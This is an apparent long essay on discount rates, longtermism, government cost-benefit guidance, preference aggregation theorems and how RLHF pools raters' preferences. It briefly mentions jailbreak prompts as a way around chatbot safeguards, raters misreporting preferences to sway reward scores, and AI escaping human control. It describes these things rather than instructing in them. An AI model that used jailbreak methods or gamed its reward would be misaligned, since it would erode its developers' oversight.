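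Special concern for those close to us is a persuasive reason to give more weight to our children and grandchildren, but it does not support a constant discount rate. People living 200 and 300 years from now are equally strangers to us, yet a rate of 1% a year gives the later group only 37% of the weight of the earlier one. Special concern also justifies helping some people first more easily than it justifies harming others. A father may pay for his daughter's education instead of a stranger's, but he may not dump rubbish in a stranger's garden to save his daughter the trouble of taking it out.

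### Taking the rate from markets

Nordhaus thought economists should choose δ and η to fit the returns people earn on their savings and investments. If money earns 5.5% a year, $10,000 invested today will be worth about $2.1 million in a century. Spending it now to prevent a loss of $1 million in a century would leave our descendants worse off than investing it for them. This argument does not depend on caring less about future people. Nordhaus also objected to experts replacing the public's preferences with their own, and described Stern's approach as "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

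The investment argument works only if someone makes the investment and no later generation spends it. Otherwise our descendants suffer the loss without compensation. Money also can't easily make up for some losses, such as deaths.

Markets do not clearly reveal a single discount rate. Drupp and colleagues report that government bonds worldwide have returned about 1.8% a year after inflation since 1900. Shares have returned more, partly because investors expect a reward for risk. All these rates reflect choices by people alive at the time, mostly about their own money. They show how much savers want to be paid for waiting, which is different from how much those savers think a child born in 2100 should count.

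### Rates that fall over time

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed that uncertainty about the right rate can be a reason to use a lower one for more distant outcomes. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The expected value today of a future dollar is the average of its values at the two rates, and a single equivalent rate can be worked out from that average:

| Years from now | Value of $1 at 1% | Value of $1 at 5% | Average | Equivalent rate |
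|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.905 | $0.614 | $0.760 | 2.8% |
| 100 | $0.370 | $0.008 | $0.189 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $0.137 | less than $0.001 | $0.068 | 1.4% |

At a 5% discount rate, distant outcomes are worth almost nothing, so nearly all of their average value comes from the possibility that 1% is the right rate. The equivalent single rate therefore approaches 1% as outcomes get more distant.

Christian Gollier found a puzzle in this argument. If one instead averages what a dollar invested today would grow to at each rate, the equivalent rate is 4.3% at 100 years and rises with time. He and Weitzman later resolved the puzzle by accounting for how much people would need the money in each case. Their solution favours falling rates, provided that high or low returns tend to last.

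Falling rates can also threaten time consistency, the property that a plan judged best today is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a company discounts by 20% over the coming year and 2% a year after that. It considers a reform that would cost 10 next year and bring in 11 the year after. Today the reform looks worthwhile, because the extra year's delay takes only 2% off the benefit. A year later, the cost is immediate and the benefit is worth 11/1.2, or about 9.2, so the company drops the plan. Tying each rate to a calendar date avoids this reversal, but then people in different years face different rates. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) shows that groups whose members discount differently must also choose between avoiding such reversals and applying the same rates every year.

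### When the future contains most of the people

If later people count equally, their number matters a great deal. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that in our most important decisions, which option is best depends mainly on the effects on the far future. Suppose humanity could last another million years, with 10 billion people born each century, or 100 trillion in all. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 lives in expectation.

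This result depends heavily on the discount rate. With a δ of 0.1%, the million years count for as much as 1,000 undiscounted years, and the same reduction in risk is worth 100 lives. With a δ of 1%, it is worth 10 lives.

Some critics accept zero time preference but still object to longtermism. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the future is worth less if the risk of extinction stays high, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to enjoy it. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average, so the longtermist argument depends on the risk falling a long way after the present dangerous period. Others doubt that anyone loses anything if a person never comes to exist. Long-term effects may also be too unclear to guide decisions, as Greaves's own work on cluelessness suggests.

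Another worry is that a large enough future can make any probability, however small, seem worth acting on. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 100 trillion lives has an expected value of 100 lives, which is more than saving 50 for certain. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge this problem but think that the chances of reducing some risks are not that small. That is plausible for dangers such as engineered pandemics, where people can point to particular measures, but less plausible for a project justified only by multiplying a very large number by a guessed probability.

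### Rights and minimum standards

Under the methods described so far, a large enough later gain can outweigh any earlier loss. Many people reject this. Suppose one policy gives three successive generations 100 units of wellbeing each, and another gives them 40, 200 and 200. Without discounting, the second policy has the higher total, 440 units to 300, but a rule that no generation may fall below 60 would forbid it.

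Discounting could also rule out the second policy, but only with a factor below about 0.42 per generation, which would give the third generation less than a fifth of its undiscounted weight. A minimum protects the first generation without reducing the weight of later ones.

Deciding where to set the minimum is difficult. If it is 60, the rule forbids a policy that leaves a generation at 59 but allows one that leaves it at 61, even for a tiny later gain. A strict rule is also unworkable under risk, since almost any policy has some chance of pushing someone below the minimum, and it doesn't determine what to do when two generations cannot both reach the minimum.

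Rights create similar problems, because most policies change who will be born. A person harmed by pollution in 2150 may owe her existence to the policy that caused it, so it is hard to claim that the policy made her worse off. One reply is that whoever lives in 2150 will have a right to clean water, even though nobody yet knows who that will be. A philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues answered 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, including climate change, and 1.5 for everything else.

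### What experts recommend

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues sent a survey to 627 scholars, mostly economists, who had published on discounting, and 185 gave numerical answers. These respondents recommended discount rates for projects that affect several generations, with benefits already adjusted for risk. Their answers ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. More than three quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%.

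A discount rate range of 1% to 3% is closer agreement than Stern and Nordhaus reached, but present values still differ about sevenfold across it over a century. A loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at 1% and $52,000 at 3%.

The experts disagreed more about the reasons. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the highest was 8%. On average, they recommended a rate of 2.3%, but their own figures for the three terms of the Ramsey rule implied about 3.5%, so they were not simply applying the rule. Those who mentioned the growing scarcity of nature recommended rates nearly a percentage point lower than the others. Four fifths thought a rate should depend on both ethics and market returns.

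Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports that 91% of them accepted a rate of 2%, compared with 77% of economists, but the 91% is ten of the only 11 philosophers who gave an acceptable range. Of the 46 philosophers invited, 29 replied, and nearly half of those gave no numbers, often because they did not think a few parameters could capture the problem.

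The agreement also depends on two differences that happen to cancel out. The median philosopher had a lower δ than the median economist (0.075% against 0.5%) but a higher η (1.25 against 1). With growth of 1.6% a year, the economists' median forecast, the Ramsey rule gives both a discount rate of about 2.1%. If growth stopped, a loss of $1 million in 100 years would be worth about $928,000 today to the philosopher and $607,000 to the economist. No one in the survey actually held the median philosopher's combination of views.

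### What governments use

American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance on regulations from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the 2003 version, OMB told them to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3% rate represents the public's time preference, and the 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital.

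In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced the 3% and 7% discount rates for regulations with a rate of 2%. The new rate was lower for effects further in the future, reaching 1.1% for those between 2164 and 2172, according to National Law Review. President Trump later issued an executive order directing OMB to reinstate the 2003 version of Circular A-4, and OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. That April, Vought (2025) also reinstated the 1992 guidance for federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. The rates that OMB (2026) published in March are for leases and cost-effectiveness comparisons, so they do not replace the 3% and 7% rates for regulations.

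*Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that campaigns on environmental data, says the law requires peer review of such guidance and that none had begun nearly ten months after the order. It also notes that government software for estimating the benefits of clean air still defaulted to a 2% rate, so staff had to enter the other rates by hand.

Britain has used the Ramsey rule since 2003. Its standard discount rate of 3.5% consists of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for the wealth effect and 1% for catastrophic risk. According to HM Treasury, the rate falls to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, and since 2018 calculations have stopped at 125 years. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* kept the 3.5% rate in 2026.

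Freeman and Groom's review, dated 30 June 2026, recommends starting at 3% instead. The assumption of 2% growth came from the years 1949 to 1999, and they would lower it to 1.5%. Their advice does not represent Treasury policy. The table applies each set of rates to the same loss:

| Guidance | Discount rate | Value today of losing $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version (in force again since 2025) | 3% and 7% | $52,000 and $1,200 |
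| US, 2023 version | 2%, falling later | At least $138,000 |
| UK, current schedule | 3.5%, then 3%, then 2.5% | $51,000 |
| UK, recommended in 2026 | 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25% | $78,000 |
| UK, recommended for projects like pandemic preparations | 1.5%, then 1%, then 0.75% | $339,000 |

The choice of discount rate affects policy. Nesje and colleagues report that during Trump's first term, raising the rate from 3% to 7% cut the government's estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide to about a seventh of its previous value. New York State lowered its rate from 3% to 2%, and its estimate rose from $40 to $125 a ton.

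Freeman and Groom would also stop officials from testing their results at several discount rates, because they think the Treasury should have one best view of social welfare. For projects that affect several generations, officials would instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that people could discuss fairness separately. Those figures would help readers who reject the Treasury's δ. But publishing results at several rates lets readers see immediately when a decision depends on a disputed number, and publishing only one result makes it look more certain than the surveys justify.

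### Present harms and future risks from AI

People who work on AI policy disagree about whether to focus on harms already happening, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, or on the risk that more advanced systems will escape human control. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

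In disputes over whether to put present harms or the risk of extinction first, the discount rate often makes little difference, and beliefs about probability matter far more. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a catastrophe ten years away keeps 82% of its weight, and even at 5.5% it keeps 59%. But if 8 billion people could die, lowering the estimated probability from 5% to 0.01% cuts the expected loss from 400 million lives to 800,000. Someone who thinks that future people count equally can still put present harms first because she thinks extinction is very unlikely or doubts that anyone knows how to prevent it. Extinction can also be the priority for someone who cares only about people now alive, if she expects it within her lifetime.

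Fairness also matters, because biased software harms particular people, often those who are already disadvantaged, and they may reasonably object to waiting while governments deal with a danger that may never arrive. Reducing present harms might also reduce the long-term risk. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that these harms could build up and weaken societies until a further shock causes a collapse.

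*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms that exist now. The paper reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

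Reading the items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests (*P* = 0.051), and the third experiment did not replicate it.

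The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments are good evidence against one version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, while a parliament that spends a week on one law cannot spend that week on another. One concern could still displace another in how governments divide their time or funders divide their money, which the experiments did not examine.

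Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaigning organisations, argue based on tests of different messages that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they hear about extinction. If so, campaigners who worry mainly about the long term may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. However, the tests measured how messages affect concern, so they don't show which harms are larger.

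## Can one formula combine the objectives of different groups and time horizons?

Many systems serve several groups over several time horizons with a single objective, usually a weighted sum, like the score that ranks posts in a feed. Engineers like weighted sums because they are easy to compute and adjust. The economist John Harsanyi gave a more principled reason to use them in 1955, when he proved that under three conditions, a group's objective must be a weighted sum of its members' objectives.

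### When a group needs a weighted sum

Harsanyi's conditions are:

- Each member has coherent preferences about gambles as well as certain outcomes. Numbers called utilities can then represent these preferences, and the member prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility.
- The group's preferences are coherent in the same way.
- If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

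Coherence includes a rule called independence. If someone prefers A to B, she must also prefer a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, as long as the other 50% gives the same outcome in both gambles.

The third condition makes the group's value for an option depend only on the members' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two options, each member's utility for the toss is the average of her utilities for the two options, and the group's value for the toss must be the average of its values for them. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with or without an added constant, always produces that average.

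Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the theorem also assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. Two parents violate this assumption if they both want better marks but disagree about whether a later school start would improve them.

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights, and they mean little until someone makes the units of utility comparable. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, but it gives her ten times the influence on the sum. One remedy is to score everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. A family choosing between two convenient school times then counts as much as a family that would lose its childcare under one of them. Someone has to judge that the second family has more at stake, because this cannot be inferred from preferences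 alone.

### Options that no weights select

Suppose a school district has three possible timetables, which give two neighbourhoods benefits of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal. If the first neighbourhood has a weight of *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the timetables have weighted sums of 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. At least one of the first two sums is always 5 or more, so the balanced timetable never ranks first, whatever the weights.

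This is not necessarily a mistake, because if the district could alternate between the first two timetables, each neighbourhood would get an average of 5 a year, which is better for both than 4. A coin toss between the two would also give each neighbourhood an expected benefit of 5. But if the district picks one of them for many years, one neighbourhood gets nothing.

Other rules can choose the balanced timetable, though each has its own difficulties:

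| Rule | Choice | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (10, 0) or (0, 10), depending on the weights | Never selects (4, 4) |
| Constraint: at least 3 each, then the highest total | (4, 4) | With a minimum of 5, no timetable qualifies |
| Strict priority for the first neighbourhood | (10, 0) | Also prefers (10, 0) to (9.9, 100) |
| Help the worst-off | (4, 4) | Also prefers (4, 4) to (3.9, 100) |

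Constraints make most sense when there is an independent reason for the limit, such as a legal duty to provide wheelchair access. Several constraints can be impossible to meet together. For example, some fairness criteria for risk scores cannot all be met when groups have different base rates. Under strict priority, benefits to the second neighbourhood affect the choice only when the options benefit the first exactly equally, which rarely happens when benefits are measured finely.

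A gentler alternative is to add the square roots of the benefits, so that each extra unit counts less when it goes to a neighbourhood that already has plenty. The balanced timetable then scores 4 and the others about 3.2. But if the district applies this formula to expected benefits, a coin toss between the unequal timetables scores about 4.5, more than any of the three timetables. Once the coin lands, the resulting timetable scores only 3.2, so tossing again would score higher, a pattern that Harsanyi's conditions exclude.

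The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's assumptions rule out a reasonable preference. Tossing a coin to decide which of two neighbourhoods gets a prize seems fairer than handing it to one of them, but with equal weights, a group that follows the assumptions must value both procedures equally. Diamond's objection is a good one if people care about having a fair chance as well as about what they get.

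Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, studied which rule people use when they choose for others by asking 60 people to choose between sets of payments to groups of three. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest as if they also disliked inequality. After accounting for these two concerns, the experimenters found that the position of the worst-off member made little difference. This result describes how people divided small sums in a laboratory, so it does not show that a district may neglect its worst-off families.

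### Arrow's theorem

A weighted sum requires information about how much each person gains or loses. Often a group has only rankings, such as ballots. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
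- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put a third option.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method of combining rankings. It does not show that collective choice can never be rational or fair, though people sometimes read it that way. The theorem does not apply to weighted sums of comparable utilities, which use more information than rankings. Majority voting also gives a consistent ranking in some cases, such as when parents differ only in their ideal start time, each prefers times closer to that ideal, and the number of voters is odd. A group can also give up one of the theorem's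 four conditions, and chatbot developers usually give up the third, often without having decided to.

### What a chatbot's reward score represents

Developers train chatbots with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score *u*. Under the usual assumption, the probability that answer *a* beats answer *b* is:

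P(*a* beats *b*) = e<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> / (e<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> + e<sup>*u*(*b*)</sup>)

The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. Many people make the comparisons, but the formula has only one score per answer, as though a single person had made them all. The reward model usually has no information about who preferred what.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in that case, the score ranks answers by their Borda count, given enough data and randomly chosen pairs. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the others, and the name comes from an eighteenth-century voting method.

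Suppose three out of five users prefer a short answer to a detailed one, and like a clumsy version of the detailed answer least. The other two prefer the detailed answer, then the clumsy one, then the short one. The answers win these shares of their comparisons:

| | Against short | Against detailed | Against clumsy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
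| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The detailed answer gets the highest score, although most users prefer the short one. If the developer had left out the clumsy answer, which everyone likes less than the detailed one, the short answer would have scored highest. A developer can therefore change what a chatbot learns just by changing which answers people compare.

These scores also give people an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three users who like the short answer claimed to prefer the clumsy answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 40% and the short answer would win. However, most people who rate answers probably know too little about the other raters to misreport effectively.

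One proposed remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree or are judging by different standards. One test used a dataset in which some raters favoured helpful answers and others favoured harmless ones. The model detected the conflict without being told which ratings came from which group. Marking down answers with a wide range of scores also made the model much less likely to favour answers produced by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. This method can show a developer where people disagree, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

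### How far pooled preferences can fall short

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the minority who need the money.

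A measure called distortion puts a number on this kind of loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, for the population where the method does worst. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user chooses between answers *x* and *y* with some randomness:

P(user prefers *x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))</sup>)

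The number β controls how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. If β is 5, a user who gains 1 from an answer chooses it about 99% of the time, and a user who gains 0.12 chooses it about 65% of the time. The first user's gain is about eight times as large, but the rate at which she chooses the better answer is only about three times as far from 50%, so comparisons under-represent strong preferences.

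Now suppose 20% of students gain 1 from an answer that mentions the grant, and 80% gain 0.12 from an answer that leaves it out. The answer without the grant wins about 52% of comparisons, so it gets the higher score. But it gives students an average utility of 0.096, less than half the 0.2 they would get from the other answer.

A better algorithm cannot fully solve this if each user makes only one comparison. A 52% win rate could come from a large majority with mild preferences and a small minority with strong ones, or from a population that barely cares either way, and the data do not show which. Gölz and colleagues proved that for any method in this situation, the distortion is at least:

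β/2 × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

With β at 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method can leave a population with 40% of the achievable average.

RLHF can do much worse. Developers usually keep the trained chatbot close to the original model, and under this restriction RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. With some ways of choosing the pairs, the distortion has no upper limit. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the mixture of answers that would at least tie with any other permitted mixture in head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion stays close to β/2, which is about as low as any method can guarantee.

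These are worst cases, and the proofs do not show how much real users lose. They also concern only average utility, so a method with low distortion could still treat a minority badly. Unlike a school timetable, a chatbot can give different people different answers. If it asked students about their family's income before advising them, much of this conflict would disappear, but the students would give up some privacy.

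### Averaging two people's patience

Suppose a couple shares its savings. One partner has a discount factor of 0.9 a year and the other 0.5, and they decide by averaging the value that each puts on an option. A benefit one year away keeps (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 70% of its value. Between years 10 and 11, the share it keeps is:

(0.9<sup>11</sup> + 0.5<sup>11</sup>) / (0.9<sup>10</sup> + 0.5<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 90%

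The impatient partner puts almost no value on anything ten years away, so the patient partner's preferences dominate distant choices.

This makes the couple reverse their plans. Offered 10 now or 12 next year, they take the 10, because 12 × 0.7 is only 8.4. Offered 10 in year 10 or 12 in year 11, they plan to wait for the 12. But when year 10 arrives, they average their preferences again and take the 10, even though neither partner's preferences have changed. Economists call this pattern present bias and often take it as a sign of weak self-control in an individual.

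The same thing happens in larger groups. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benefit *t* years away is worth, on average, 1/(1 + *t*) of its immediate value. It keeps half its value over the first year of delay and 92% of its remaining value between years 10 and 11.

The couple could try to avoid reversals by agreeing on a single discount factor somewhere between their own. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, which a journal published in 2015, proved that this will not work either. Their example uses extreme discount factors to keep the arithmetic simple. In this version of it, each plan pays out over three years:

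| Plan | Payments | Value at a factor of 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

If one partner has a factor of 0 and the other a factor of 1, both prefer plan B to plan A. A couple that compromised on 0.5 would choose A, against the wishes of both.

Jackson and Yariv's theorem generalises this. If everyone has a different discount factor, a group objective that always respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent must follow the preferences of just one person. Their definition of time consistency also requires the group to apply the same standard every year. The problem arises only when there are more than two periods and people's discount factors differ.

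Voting does not avoid this problem. If a third person actually has a factor of 0.5, majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, the kind of cycle that majority voting can produce in Arrow's setting.

In their laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv gave group members artificial discount factors. In one choice, the earlier payment was worth 105 to both an impatient member and a patient one, while a larger, later payment was worth 32 to the impatient member and 144 to the patient one. The earlier payment had the higher total. Postponing both payments by one period changed the values to 21 and 95 for the earlier payment and 6 and 130 for the later one, so the later payment had the higher total. On this pair, more than a third of participants switched from the earlier payment to the later one. Across all such pairs, 75% showed present bias, and only one participant out of 60 was consistent.

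The participants saw what each option was worth to each member and never had to wait. This separates the effect of combining preferences from their own impatience, but the experimenters therefore did not observe anyone abandoning a plan.

### The Procrastinator's Peril

One machine can run into the same trouble if it has two objectives with different discount factors. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 a day. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values:

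| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and puts off work. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. A tutoring chatbot that balanced a pupil's relief tonight against her exam next year could make the same mistake by giving her the full answer every evening and always planning to stop the next day.

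Pitis proves that, in general, no fixed weights can combine objectives with different time horizons and keep the agent's preferences consistent over time. He starts from Harsanyi's conditions and adds dynamic consistency, which requires the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions to match its preferences tomorrow. The method for combining preferences must also work for any set of individual preferences and give each of them some influence. No method can meet all these conditions if rewards depend only on the current situation and action.

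Harsanyi's theorem makes the agent's objective a weighted sum with fixed weights, and consistency requires that objective to have a single discount factor. But this factor must be 0.9 for the work part of the sum to keep its proper weight from one day to the next, and 0.5 for the play part. The conflict disappears if every objective has the same discount factor.

Pitis's remedy is to let rewards depend on history. Each day, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned. It has to remember only one extra number for each objective.

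### Should the weights depend on the date?

Millner and Heal had proposed the same changing weights in 2018, in reply to Jackson and Yariv. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties:

- Time invariance means that a group ranks future plans in the same way every year, whatever the date and whatever has happened before.
- Stationarity means that if the group postpones two options by the same amount, its present preference between them does not change.

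Stationarity and time invariance together guarantee time consistency, but a group can be time consistent without either. If members have different discount factors, the group's preferences cannot be stationary unless one member dictates them. Without a dictator, the group must either give up time invariance or accept that it will reverse some of its plans.

If the couple gives up time invariance, they start with equal weights and multiply each partner's weight by that partner's discount factor every year. By year 10 the patient partner has 99.7% of the total weight, so the couple waits for the 12, as planned.

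Millner and Heal give an example in which this seems right, though it sounds unfair to the impatient partner. At 60, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly, and Bertha saves. A planner who ignored the past would return after ten years, see two sisters with equal claims, and give Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would object, because Ada has already had her share.

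The argument fails when different people make the decision each time. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that discovers oil and must decide in each generation how much to extract. Each generation is unlikely to follow weights that its grandparents set, so time invariance is a more realistic description, though not necessarily a better ideal. A video service whose users come and go is closer to the oil case. If it had set its weights in 2026 and let them change as they do for the twins, an impatient teenager who joined in 2036 would have almost no influence, although she had enjoyed none of the early benefits.

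Pitis worries about this too, and suggests a compromise in which the past gradually loses its influence on the weights. In his example, the agent slowly comes to value an occasional day of play. Full consistency would make it work forever after the first day, which is worth 3.20 by its original preferences. If the past's influence fades, the agent plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The agent can then respond to its new preferences while losing only about 3% by its original ones. How quickly the influence should fade is another value judgement, and Pitis tests the idea only on this invented agent.

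Millner and Heal also dispute what the laboratory experiment showed. Participants never returned to an earlier decision, so they could not break a plan, and their choices are evidence only against stationarity. This criticism seems right. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which found considerable support for a model in which the partners' weights change over time. Some real couples may therefore be more consistent than the experiment suggests.

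### Which objectives apply?

All these formulas start with a list of objectives. Zhou and colleagues argue that for chatbots and other AI systems, making the list is often the harder part, because the right objectives depend on the situation.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a document. The chatbot scores "summarise it" 9 for helpfulness and 8 for accuracy, and "ask about permission first" 4 and 8. It should summarise the document if it belongs to the user, but ask first if it contains another person's medical records. If the scores are the same in both cases, any one weighted sum will rank the two actions the same way, so it must get one case wrong.

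Zhou and colleagues prove this in general, but they accept that a single score can work once it includes the relevant context. The formula fails here because it doesn't account for whose record the document is. If a developer added a privacy penalty of 20 that applied only to other people's records, an equally weighted sum would get both cases right.

They still object to treating privacy as a penalty, because a helpful enough answer could outweigh the penalty. In their proposal, the system first identifies which objectives and constraints apply and whom the action could affect. It then discards every action that breaks one of those constraints and chooses the most useful of the rest. If no action remains, or the system cannot tell which constraints apply, it should ask a question, refuse, or refer the matter to a person.

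This position paper reports no experiments, but it proposes testing the idea with pairs of cases that have nearly the same request in different contexts, like the two documents. Researchers could measure how often a system detects the relevant constraint and how often it refuses harmless requests. By the paper's standard, a single score is good enough if it ranks actions much as people would, rarely breaks a constraint, and continues to do both in unusual conditions.

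Until someone runs such tests, it is unclear whether the proposal would beat a well-designed weighted sum. The part of the system that identifies the context could make a mistake, which would switch off the constraint meant to protect someone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also say their proposal leaves largely open who has the authority to define the objectives and how the people affected could challenge them.

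## How can decisions be made without agreement on the objective?

Zhou and colleagues leave open who should define a chatbot's objectives, and the same question arises for every data-driven system. A city or company usually has to act before people agree on the answer. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect way of combining people's rankings of objectives. But people may still accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair say in it or can change it later.

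### Models that vote on people's behalf

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, arranges for volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers choose who gets each donation, and one dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whatever was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to share the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how far to ask volunteers to drive to reach people in greater need.

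Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let the people involved build the rule. The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. The method has four steps:

1. Each participant compares 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differ in travel time, local poverty, the date of their last donation and other factors. A program learns from these choices how much weight the participant gives each factor.
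2. Participants can also write a scoring rule by hand, then pick whichever model better reflects their views. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule.
3. When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, in which last place earns no points, the place above it earns one, and so on.
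4. A dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

Participants also proposed how to divide the votes among the groups, giving on average 46% to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Suppose the staff's models rank three food pantries A, C, B, and everyone else's models rank them B, A, C. If there are 100 votes, and each gives two points to the first-ranked pantry and one to the second, A gets 46 × 2 + 54 × 1 = 146 points and B gets 54 × 2 = 108. A wins because every model ranks it first or second, although models with 54% of the votes rank B first.

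Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality between recipients on a scale from 0, where every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one gets them all. Inequality fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the system. More food went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The deliveries were simulated, so the test does not show whether dispatchers would have followed the recommendations or volunteers would have accepted the trips.

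Building the models also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives, since several cared as much about need. However, one employee's own priorities depended on how the researchers asked. Her handwritten rule favoured poor areas, but her choices between pairs favoured short trips, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She picked the model that favoured short trips as the more practical one.

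The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because the charity had no contact details for the people themselves and partly because those people knew little about how deliveries worked. Both reasons are understandable, but in many other systems they would also exclude the people with most at stake.

### Asking the public about a chatbot

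A chatbot has far more users than a food charity, so developers have tried surveys. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, then compared their views with its Model Spec, its public description of their intended behaviour. OpenAI reports that people largely agreed with the document and that it made some changes where they did not, but the company still decided which disagreements would lead to changes.

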